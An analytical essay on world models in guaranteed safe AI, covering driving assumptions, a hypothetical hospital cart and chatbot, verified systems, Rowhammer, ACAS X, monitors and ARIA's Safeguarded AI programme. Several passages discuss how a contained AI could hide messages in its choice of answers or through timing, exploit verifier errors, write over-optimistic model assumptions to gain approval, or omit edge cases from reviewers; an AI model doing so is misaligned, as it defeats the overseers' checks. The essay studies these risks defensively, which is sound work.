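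The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions that developers have to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of deciding what is foreseeable with the example of whether a driver would really allow for a pedestrian near the road jumping out at any moment. IEEE (2024) added a recommended practice for choosing values for the assumptions, updating them as a situation develops and validating them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to extract information on how road users behave, and expressed the resulting assumptions as limits on motion.

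So RSS does need an empirical theory of drivers, though one much smaller than a model that predicts them. Part of that theory concerns custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Proving that the car is not to blame

A limit on braking still doesn't rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. They therefore prove a weaker claim, that the car never *causes* an accident. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a similar approach by Althoff and others, who calculate the areas that other road users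 could reach but leave out behaviour that would make those users solely responsible for an accident.

Under the RSS rules for pedestrians, for example, cars must allow for someone standing in a residential street to accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction for half a second and then brake equally hard. The person can cover 50 cm in that time, so cars have to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. But if someone is waiting at a red light, an approaching car can be driven on the assumption that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them and is blameless under RSS.

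This may be a sensible standard for traffic, where the law already assigns blame, but it wouldn't satisfy the delivery cart's specification, which limits the probability of a collision whoever is at fault. A confused patient who wanders in front of the cart is the kind of person the hospital wants to protect. To use RSS for the cart, the engineers would have to change the specification or add such patients to the model.

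### A virus and a cell

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment for other highly complex systems. The human body is one example. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the 2024 proposal, argues that predicting how virulent a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a simulation is necessary only for a precise prediction, like how many times a particular person will cough.

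She argues that we can guarantee a virus won't infect anyone just by comparing each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. The model covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and is used to check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair of proteins allows entry, what would happen later in the body doesn't matter.

The model would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann suggests stockpiling antibodies against the proteins it flags, so that laboratories need only refuse sequences that no antibody works against. She admits all this is beyond current capabilities. The model would also have to cover every way into a cell. Influenza viruses, for instance, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model of proteins alone would miss this route.

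Even so, the over-approximation could be useful because infection depends on a step that scientists can study separately. Similarly, a driver's mood affects the car behind only through the motion of the driver's own car.

### A system that talks to people

Now suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and wants to limit the probability that a patient comes to harm after reading a message. Let *R*(*m*) be the set of responses to message *m* that the model allows, and *h*(*r*) the probability of harm if the patient responds in way *r*. The verifier has to calculate

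$$\max_{r\in R(m)} h(r).$$

If the model allows every response to every message, the set of possible responses *R*(*m*) is the same for every message *m* and includes swallowing the whole packet of tablets. The worst case is then equally bad for "take one tablet with food", "ask your nurse" and instructions for making poison, so the verifier has to reject them all and the guarantee is vacuous.

Measuring harm against what would have happened without the message, as ARIA's thesis proposes for some specifications, doesn't solve the problem, because the model also allows for a patient who would have been fine without the message but swallows the packet after reading it.

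The engineers could narrow the set by assuming that patients who read "take one tablet" never take more than two, but somebody has to test that assumption. Studies of existing leaflets would provide some evidence, but only about the sentences in those leaflets. A chatbot can write untested sentences, and a very capable one might find some that people react to in unusual ways.

If engineers drop the limit on the front car's braking, the following car needs a gap 25 m longer but can still drive, whereas the chatbot can't say anything if they drop all limits on how patients respond. Tyres and brakes limit what a driver can do, but nobody has found a quantity that similarly limits what people might do after reading a text.

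### The demand for a model of psychology

Ammann writes that the 2024 proposal is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. A reader who had worked on program synthesis (writing programs automatically) commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that they strongly expected the approach to fail in this case. The reader asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or of a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it.

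Another reader, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called the claim that sound over-approximations could avoid being vacuous "risible". This reader also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when discussing why it matters.

Ammann's post doesn't offer a model of psychology. She says the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She also excludes AI systems capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Presumably such a system could act through effects missing from the world model.

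For systems below that limit, she proposes containment, so that people receive only answers that the verifier has approved.

### Limiting the AI's choice of answers

An approved answer might still contain a hidden message. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is correct and the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

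Suppose the hospital asks an AI for a staff rota and 1,000 rotas satisfy the rules. An AI that may return any of them, or decline, has 1,001 options, so each reply can carry about 10 bits of information. Over 100 requests it could pass on about 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of 125 characters. A chatbot that chooses 100 words freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can convey as much in one reply. The hospital can prevent hidden messages in the rotas by asking for the cheapest one and, if there is a tie, the one that comes first alphabetically. But the AI then has to prove that no cheaper rota exists, which is usually much harder than finding a good one. Ammann would also accept a looser requirement that only caps the information in the AI's choice.

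A third reader used this idea to answer the demand for a model of psychology. The over-approximation would be that people are safe from any manipulation of less than *N* bits, and operators would stop using the AI after *N* one-bit answers. The reader listed several problems with it:

- Nobody knows a good value for *N*.
- A thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year.
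- The AI could leak extra bits through the time or energy it takes to answer.
- Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so the physical environment would need separate proofs.

This is an over-approximation, and it seems plausible for small *N*. But it limits only the AI's freedom to choose, and the answer can be as long as the question requires. If somebody asks for the leaflet that would persuade the most patients to refuse a vaccine, and only one leaflet fits that description, the AI needs only one bit to deliver it. The operators would also have to restrict the questions to those with harmless answers, which again requires a theory of how people respond when an answer is meant to influence its readers.

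### How much work is left

The reader who had worked on program synthesis foresaw a reply like this and asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that an AI could prove correct and unique. Ammann says suitable domains are more common than people might think and many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, but she gives no figure. Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, goes further in his own comment, claiming that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could do just as well on any problem people want solved. This is plausible for rotas and chip designs, but nobody knows how to state "reassure this patient before surgery" as a formal problem.

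Narrow tasks can also depend on people. Ammann considers the approach less suitable where individual actions matter and the law of large numbers doesn't average them out. In an electricity grid it often does, so the model doesn't have to predict any particular household. Suppose a million households each have a 5 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment. On average 50,000 kettles are on, and if the households act independently, the chance of more than 51,000 is about two in a million.

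But independence is another assumption about people. Many households boil a kettle at half-time in a televised football match, and an AI that managed the grid by sending out prices could make them act together at other times too. The engineers could avoid the assumption by planning for every kettle to be on at once, but with 3 kW kettles the grid would then need 3,000 MW for them instead of the usual 150 MW.

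## When the model is wrong

Engineers who plan for every kettle being switched on at once have recognized that households may not act independently, but a model can also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Several research teams have looked for such mistakes in verified systems and in the assumptions behind their proofs.

### Servers that came with proofs

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes each keep copies of the same data on several servers and have a machine-checked proof about how consistent the copies stay. The team read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated network messages, cut disk writes short and faked operating system errors.

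Eleven of the 16 bugs found involved the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. The proofs relied on a description of how this layer behaves. This description served as the systems' world model, and it was wrong in several ordinary ways.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request without seeing the request. Verdi's developers assumed that a crash couldn't interrupt certain disk operations. Their program erased its old backup before it finished saving the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi's proof also left out memory limits. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up crashed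 because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory.

Two more bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools failed to detect the prover's crash message and then reported every program as passing.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. The proofs covered these rules, which are notoriously hard to implement. Among 555 bugs reported over a year in four widely used unverified systems, the team counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they covered. The bugs the team did find in the verified systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part, where the developers had made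 wrong assumptions about its surroundings.

### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that this is false for many ordinary memory chips. A chip stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. A program that repeatedly reads from one row can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, an effect researchers call Rowhammer.

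A later summary of the work, *RowHammer* (2016), reports that 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 had the fault, including every module from 2012 and 2013. As manufacturers made the cells smaller, keeping them from affecting each other became harder. The fault is also a security problem, because a program can change another program's data just by reading its own.

Newer memory can still be attacked. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on DDR5 memory worked on only 1 of 10 modules. The surrounding electronics made it harder to access a row often enough for the attack to work, though the cells were no sturdier than before. A later attack, Phoenix, got around these defences.

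A model that lets any bit flip at any time would be sound, but verifiers could use it to prove almost nothing about any program, so a useful model has to limit which bits can flip and when. In a draft paper, Naseredini and Berger investigate whether the usual mathematical descriptions of programs can include Rowhammer without modelling the chip's physics. They say existing methods for proving that secrets don't leak need an explicit account of how reading one memory location can randomly change another.

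Timing causes a similar difficulty. Sison (2026) explains that a program's speed depends on what other programs have left in the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data). The standard interface between hardware and software does not specify speed, so a model can describe that interface perfectly and still miss a leak through timing.

### Checking advice to pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which the designers computed with a Markov decision process that includes the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn.

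Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table against a second model that they wrote themselves. In their model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the pilot obeys within a fixed delay, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

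For each piece of advice, the team proved which starting positions and speeds are safe. They then compared the results with the table at 648,591,384,375 points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 2.3 per cent of the points, or 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision in the model but other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no advice would have been safe.

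In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, the aircraft would pass each other's altitude about ten seconds before they met horizontally. The table advises "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off and has a near collision some 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

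Many of the other counterexamples may be false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. But the model also leaves out some dangers, since a real intruder might turn. So neither a counterexample nor a safe point in the model establishes whether the advice would be safe in real flight.

Later work removed some of these assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for later advice, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) let the other aircraft manoeuvre. The 2021 paper still had to limit the other aircraft's vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

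The first flight model was crude but still exposed a real flaw. Engineers who use a model to find faults can check each counterexample and discard the false ones, but if they use it to certify safety, they have to defend every assumption that might hide a collision.

### Software that expert attackers could not break

The strongest practical evidence for proofs comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

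The programme began by giving professional security testers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, lock out its operator and fly it themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it never misuses memory in the ways attackers commonly exploit, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The testers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and couldn't break in.

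For the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera application that ran on Linux, and used the seL4 microkernel to separate it from the critical software. They gave the testers full control of the Linux part from the start. During a flight, the testers destroyed the camera application but couldn't disturb anything the quadcopter needed to fly.

These proofs concerned memory, messages and the separation between programs, so the model could omit wind, birds and other aircraft. The proofs didn't show that the quadcopter would avoid a tree.

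The rules of the tests matched the assumptions of the proofs. The testers couldn't touch the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked, so the rules would presumably have excluded an attack like Rowhammer. Jamming the radio wouldn't have contradicted the proofs either, because they covered only messages that arrived. The tests are good evidence that proofs can stop remote attacks through software bugs, but they provide little evidence about attacks that the rules excluded.

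Fisher and colleagues report a similar result for CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). A testing tool called Csmith found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section, though it found some in the middle section of every other compiler tested.

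### How small errors add up

A model that is almost always right can still be wrong at some point during a long run. Let ε be an upper limit on the probability that, at the next step, the world does something the model doesn't allow. Suppose this limit holds whatever has happened so far. The model then gets through one step with probability at least 1 − ε, two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and *n* steps with probability at least

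$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 0.37 for ε = 0.001 and 0.999 for ε = 0.000001. The errors don't have to be independent, because the limit applies after every possible history.

The formula also covers models whose probabilities are slightly off. Suppose that for every set of next states, the model's probability differs from the true one by at most ε. We can then pair real runs with model runs so that two paired runs that have matched so far diverge at the next step with probability at most ε.

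For the delivery cart, a 200 m run at 2 m/s takes 100 seconds, or 400 quarter-second steps. Suppose the verifier shows that the collision probability in the model is at most 0.0004. The specification allows 0.0005, which leaves 0.0001 for model error. Spread over 400 steps, that is 0.00000025 per step, or one error in 4 million steps. At 200 runs a day, this would allow about one error every 50 days.

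This is stricter than necessary, because the calculation treats every error as a collision. Usually nobody will be in the way when the cart slides 10 cm further than the model allows. But to relax the requirement, the engineers have to show which errors are harmless, which requires a better model.

### Systems that seek out the errors

The formula works only if ε holds for everything the system might do. Engineers often know only an average error rate over ordinary use, which can be very misleading. For example, the usual model of memory is excellent on average because ordinary programs rarely read one row often enough to flip a bit in the next, but a Rowhammer attack does so deliberately.

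An AI system can find errors in a model without trying to harm anyone. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the cart's planner looks for the fastest route that the verifier will approve. The cart has to slow down for wet floors that are in the model but may cross missing ones at full speed, so the fastest approved routes will tend to be those where the model has missed a wet floor.

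The effect grows with the number of plans the system examines. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one plan in 1,000. A system that picks a plan at random gets a wrongly approved one with probability 0.001. A system that examines 1,000 independent plans and prefers those that exploit an error finds at least one such plan with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With 10,000 plans, the probability is above 0.9999.

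Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the system fewer choices. With only 20 routes, the probability that any of them exploits an error is about 2 per cent. Engineers can instead use a limit that holds in every case, such as the hardest the car in front can brake. If the limit is true, it gives the optimiser nothing to exploit. But random testing alone can't establish that it is true, because an optimiser may find a case that random tests would almost never reach.

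### What a clean test record supports

Testing works better for quantities that the AI system can't influence much. The earlier calculation for the cart used 0.0002 as the highest rate at which its brakes slip in an emergency stop. To support that figure, engineers can make many emergency stops and count the slips. If the true rate is *r* and the stops are independent, the probability of *N* stops without a slip is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. They choose *N* so that

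$$(1-0.0002)^N \le 0.05 .$$

The engineers need at least 14,978 stops without a slip to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the slip rate is below 0.0002. This means that if the rate were 0.0002 or higher, they would get such a record at most 5 per cent of the time. On a test rig that makes one stop every 30 seconds, the test takes a little over five days. If there is a single slip, they need about 23,700 stops in total to make the same claim.

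The hospital could support the collision limit directly with 6,000 complete runs without a collision, but it would have to repeat them whenever somebody changed the neural network. The brake data from 15,000 stops would remain valid after such a change, and engineers could also use the data in models of other hospitals.

A world model usually depends on several measurements. If ten separate tests each have a 5 per cent chance of giving a limit that is too low, the probability that all ten limits are right may be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, the engineers need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each. For the brakes, that takes roughly 26,500 clean stops.

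These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. Stops with new brake pads on a dry floor don't provide a limit for worn pads on a wet one. The engineers could instead test with the most worn pads, the heaviest load and the wettest floor that the hospital permits. If those conditions are the worst, the limit also covers milder ones, but the engineers need an argument from physics to show that they are. A new floor polish could make the results obsolete, and nobody could tell from the old data.

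### Checking the model during operation

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a system has to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, because conditions change. In Zou's example, an autonomous vehicle validated for certain levels of visibility and sensor quality has to notice when conditions fall outside those levels and work out what that means for safety.

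A *run-time monitor* makes such checks. Suppose the model assumes that the cart can always stop from 2 m/s within 2 m. The cart's speed must then fall by at least 0.25 m/s in each quarter-second of braking. If a monitor measures a fall of only 0.12 m/s, the floor is more slippery than the model allows. The monitor can then limit the cart to a crawl for the rest of the run and alert the staff.

However, the cart is already sliding when the monitor detects this. On that floor it needs about 4 m to stop, so it would hit a person 2 m ahead at about 1.4 m/s. The engineers could make the cart brake briefly before every crossing to test the floor. This takes time, and it doesn't detect a wet patch that begins just beyond the tested spot.

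A monitor can also check what the system is about to do. Jeannin and colleagues suggested comparing each piece of ACAS X's advice with the regions proved safe during flight and substituting safe advice where necessary. The quadcopter and helicopter in HACMS had a monitor that overrode any behaviour that would take them out of a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that in the final demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave its zone, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came with a camera.

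When a monitor steps in, it hands control to a backup controller of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The backup's proof also needs a world model. If the main controller and the backup both assume a dry floor, the same puddle makes both fail. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in systems where one learned model both predicts outcomes and evaluates them, since an error in the shared parts can affect both the predictions and the evaluations. A backup is therefore more useful if it has its own sensors and allows for the longest stopping distance on any floor in the building.

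Shorter guarantees help less than the formula might suggest. With ε = 0.001, the model gets through 10 steps with probability 0.99 and 1,000 steps with probability 0.37, but the probability of getting through 100 consecutive periods of 10 steps is also 0.37. Shorter periods help if the system measures the positions of the cart and the people again between them, because small prediction errors then don't build up. They also let the verifier refuse to renew its approval if a monitor has found that the floor is wet.

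None of these measures helps much when a single action does irreversible harm. A monitor can't take back a message after a patient has acted on it. It also can't detect a harm that its sensors don't measure or its specification omits. Young (2025) claims that every specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete, and instead looks for physical limits that hold whatever the software does (*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*). A motor too weak to move a cart faster than 0.5 m/s would be such a limit, but it wouldn't prevent the cart from blocking a fire exit.

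### Has the problem only moved?

Andrew Dickson, who raised the example of the virus, also objects more broadly to proofs about the physical world. He argues that nobody can collect enough data about the initial conditions, and that sciences such as biology lack complete theories from which to calculate what happens next.

The first objection matters little for the cart, because a sound model can cover every possible starting state and the cart can slow down. The objection is stronger for a drug, because a model that has to cover every physiology consistent with a patient's test results may include some in which almost any drug does harm.

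Omohundro replied to the point about missing theories that physicists already know the basic laws governing everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models of its own field. Another participant answered that people seldom derive the higher-level models from the basic laws. Somebody who knew only quantum theory and had never seen an experiment couldn't work out in detail how water freezes under pressure, and engineers fill such gaps with measurements.

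A missing theory is a much bigger problem for modeling biology than for modeling brakes. A test rig can measure a brake's slip rate in five days, so nobody needs to derive it from quantum theory. There is no comparable test for everything a new molecule might do in the body over 20 years.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, raises a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification to be one of the methods people use, but he argues that the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

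He gives two examples of the difficulty. Computers store a neural network's numbers with limited precision, and he says proofs that treat them as exact real numbers lead to irrelevant conclusions. He also thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The usual reply is that every safety method makes assumptions and a formal model at least makes them explicit. seL4's developers defend their list of assumptions the same way. Testing relies on future conditions resembling the tests. Threat modelling relies on a complete list of threats, and few people would have listed repeated reads of the same memory before researchers discovered Rowhammer.

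The study of verified servers gives this reply some support. Fonseca and colleagues used what they had learned to build testing tools that skip the verified code and focus on where it meets everything else. The tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So the proofs had left a much smaller area to check, and ordinary testing worked well there.

But writing assumptions down doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. The developers of those servers hadn't noticed some of theirs, such as unlimited memory. Other assumptions are explicit but too broad to test. "The hardware works correctly", for example, covers Rowhammer and every other fault a chip might have.

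Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strongest where people can't test the assumptions. For the cart, a list of threats would include wet floors, worn brakes and children running out of wards. The engineers need the same list to write the world model, which they can then use to calculate whether the combined risk stays below 0.0005 per run. For a new DNA sequence, people could write a similar list but would have no measured limits to put into the calculation.

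## Whether the model must be made by AI, and whether people must be able to read it

A few engineers could write the delivery cart's world model themselves. For a new drug or a chatbot, the job looks so large that supporters of formal guarantees often expect AI to do most of it, and many also want people to be able to read the result. Who writes a model and whether people can read it are separate questions, because a learning system can produce a model that a ward nurse understands, while an engineer can write one that no colleague can follow.

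### The argument for AI-made models

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have written adequate models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings, and that scientists have written simulators of epidemics and particle physics. They think building a model by hand probably gives the best understanding of what it assumes and where it applies. But some AI systems deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. People may be unable to write an accurate enough model of these settings entirely by hand, in which case a machine has to learn or generate it.

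Hand-built models have a good but imperfect record. The simple flight model for ACAS X exposed a flaw in the system's table of advice to pilots, but the developers of the verified servers got several ordinary facts about disks and networks wrong. The epidemic simulators are weaker evidence, because a forecast can be useful without covering every possible outbreak, whereas a sound world model must cover them all.

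"Too complex to model by hand" can mean that the work would take too long, or that nobody knows what to write. AI could clearly help if time is the obstacle. In a May 2026 call for proposals, Ammann's programme at ARIA says that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. At that rate, roughly 340 lines per person-year, verifying a hospital system of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

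An AI's ability to write a model faster doesn't help much when nobody knows what to write. For example, nobody has measured a new molecule's effects over 20 years, so the AI would lack that data too. It might find patterns across more papers than any person could read, or suggest good experiments, but somebody would still have to run those experiments.

AI also isn't always needed where people can't write a precise model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues modelled human drivers with a few limits on acceleration and braking, and engineers can often restrict a system until a crude model is enough. The argument for using AI is strongest when a specification needs a precise model of something complicated, most of the relevant facts are already known, and the obstacle is the labour of writing the model.

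Greenblatt had described Dalrymple's plan as one in which people build the model manually. Skalse replied that the approach doesn't depend on this, since people could write the model themselves, write it together with language models, or train a network to do the job. The approach doesn't require AI either, and parts of the same model can be made in different ways. For example, engineers could write the part about the cart's brakes by hand and let a learning system draft the part about walkers.

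### What AI can write so far

The most direct evidence concerns models of software. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the code of eleven real programs and asked for a formal model of each in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's variables, starting states and possible steps. Experts need months or years to write such a model for a large system.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to grade the models automatically, without relying on human judges or on another language model's opinion. They first checked that a model was grammatical and that it ran without errors. Neither shows that it describes the right program, so they added two further tests:

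- They recorded what the real program did and checked whether some run of the model matched the record. If the cart's log showed a stop of 1.8 m and the model allowed at most 0.5 m, no run would match, and the model would be too narrow.
- They checked whether the model had properties that the real program should have, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock. This catches models that are too loose. A model in which anything can happen matches every record, but it fails here.

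The best language models did well on small programs, such as a 213-line lock from an operating system, but had limited success with large ones, such as implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. For each program in *SysMoBench*, Cheng and colleagues had already listed the actions that the formal model had to include and the details that it should leave out. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of the work of modelling a hospital corridor.

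*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports on more than 2,700 attempts by 30 language models to write TLA+ from descriptions in ordinary language. Only 26.6 per cent of the attempts were grammatical, and only 8.6 per cent passed the model checker. These figures are probably a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026, since the test included small models (an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek r1 beat the 70-billion one). The *SysMoBench* results are also a year old.

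AI has done much better at finding programs and proofs once somebody supplies the specification. Ammann's programme cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for which language models had to write verified code. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in the proof assistant Lean. These tasks are too different from TLA+ modelling for a direct comparison, but one would expect AI to do better on them because a proof checker can establish exactly whether the code meets its specification, and there is no such check for a model of the world.

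### Proofs need no trust, but assumptions do

If a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers. It doesn't matter whether the stranger is honest or how long it took to find the factors.

Formal proofs have the same advantage. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so even a careless or hostile AI can be used to search for one. In Ammann's programme, the principle is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". For neural controllers, Ammann wants AI to train certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The checker itself must be correct, and a serious failure in one of IronFleet's tools shows that it may not be.

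Suppose the AI also writes the cart's world model, and the engineers reward it when the cart passes. The AI sets the friction coefficient at 0.3 or more on every floor, so in the model the cart stops from 2 m/s within about 0.7 m. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.05, the real cart needs about 4 m. The checker still accepts the proof, because it takes the friction limit as given and every step after that is valid. This can happen without the AI intending any harm, if it learns that models with high-friction floors get approved.

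Formal checks can catch some bad assumptions. If two assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, including that the cart is safe. A tool can rule out a contradiction by producing one run that satisfies all the assumptions. But an assumption such as "every floor has a friction coefficient of at least 0.3" can be consistent with the others and still be false, and someone has to measure a floor to find that out.

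An AI can propose assumptions, but each one needs support from outside the AI, such as a measurement, a regulation or the judgement of someone who knows the ward. An assumption needs no new support if it is only a weaker version of one already accepted. If the engineers have accepted a range of 0.05 to 0.4 and the AI's proof works for 0.03 to 0.5, a checker can confirm that the accepted range lies inside the wider one.

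Logs like those in *SysMoBench* can expose an assumption that is too narrow, but only if they include an event that violates it. Even for this check, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to match names in the generated models with names in the logs. They found it reliable for that simple task, but a mistake could make a wrong model look right.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has reorganised its Safeguarded AI programme around fast AI and a small trusted checker. It had originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and had already funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals.

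Dalrymple then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, he said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its funding. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner. ARIA (2026) reported in April that he had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years.

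In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into tooling, both because of the speed of AI progress and because she thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient for that second reason. Many AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs, and store them in a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check. Trust would then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people would concentrate on those. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of agents.

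ARIA still expects AI to do most of the work, and stopped funding specialised AI because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly. The plan for human review is more vulnerable to misaligned or unreliable AI than the plan for proofs is. If an AI agent selects the edge cases that reviewers see, it can leave out the one that matters, and no proof checker will detect the omission. Ammann lists as an open question how much help the programme can get from AI, which depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. She also asks whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

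The £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals partly addresses this. Three to six teams are to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for an independent team to try to break the result, and one for review. Ammann's programme includes the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack route, and the assumptions about the underlying hardware and software may not hold in use.

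Cybersecurity is a relatively easy place to start. The programme's claim covers only attacks that arrive as data over a wire, not tricking staff, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels. Even so, some of the formal models it needs don't exist yet. Chip makers typically describe what a processor's instructions do in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities surface when two implementations behave differently. Good results in cybersecurity would be stronger evidence of how fast AI can verify software than of whether it can model a hospital.

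The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. The web page for Ammann's programme now invites further proposals on a rolling basis and still says the successful teams will be announced in the coming months. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several of the theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's on learning, and describes the modelling languages as tools for teams of people first and AI systems later.

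### Three meanings of "readable"

When people ask for an interpretable world model, they may want any of these:

- A person can read the whole model and follow it.
- A person can find the variables that the specification mentions and knows what they stand for.
- Experts can check the model's assumptions, including how it says one thing affects another.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Probably nobody reads a large epidemic simulator from beginning to end, but the number of infected people is a named variable, and epidemiologists can argue about the contact rates. In contrast, a formula fitted to the cart's test data might give the stopping distance in metres as 0.51 times the speed to the power 1.9. Anyone can read the formula and find the distance, but they can't tell from it which floors the tests used or whether it still holds with worn tyres.

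A safety proof would need the second property even if everyone trusted the model completely. To prove that the cart hits nobody, the verifier needs something in the model that stands for or defines hitting somebody.

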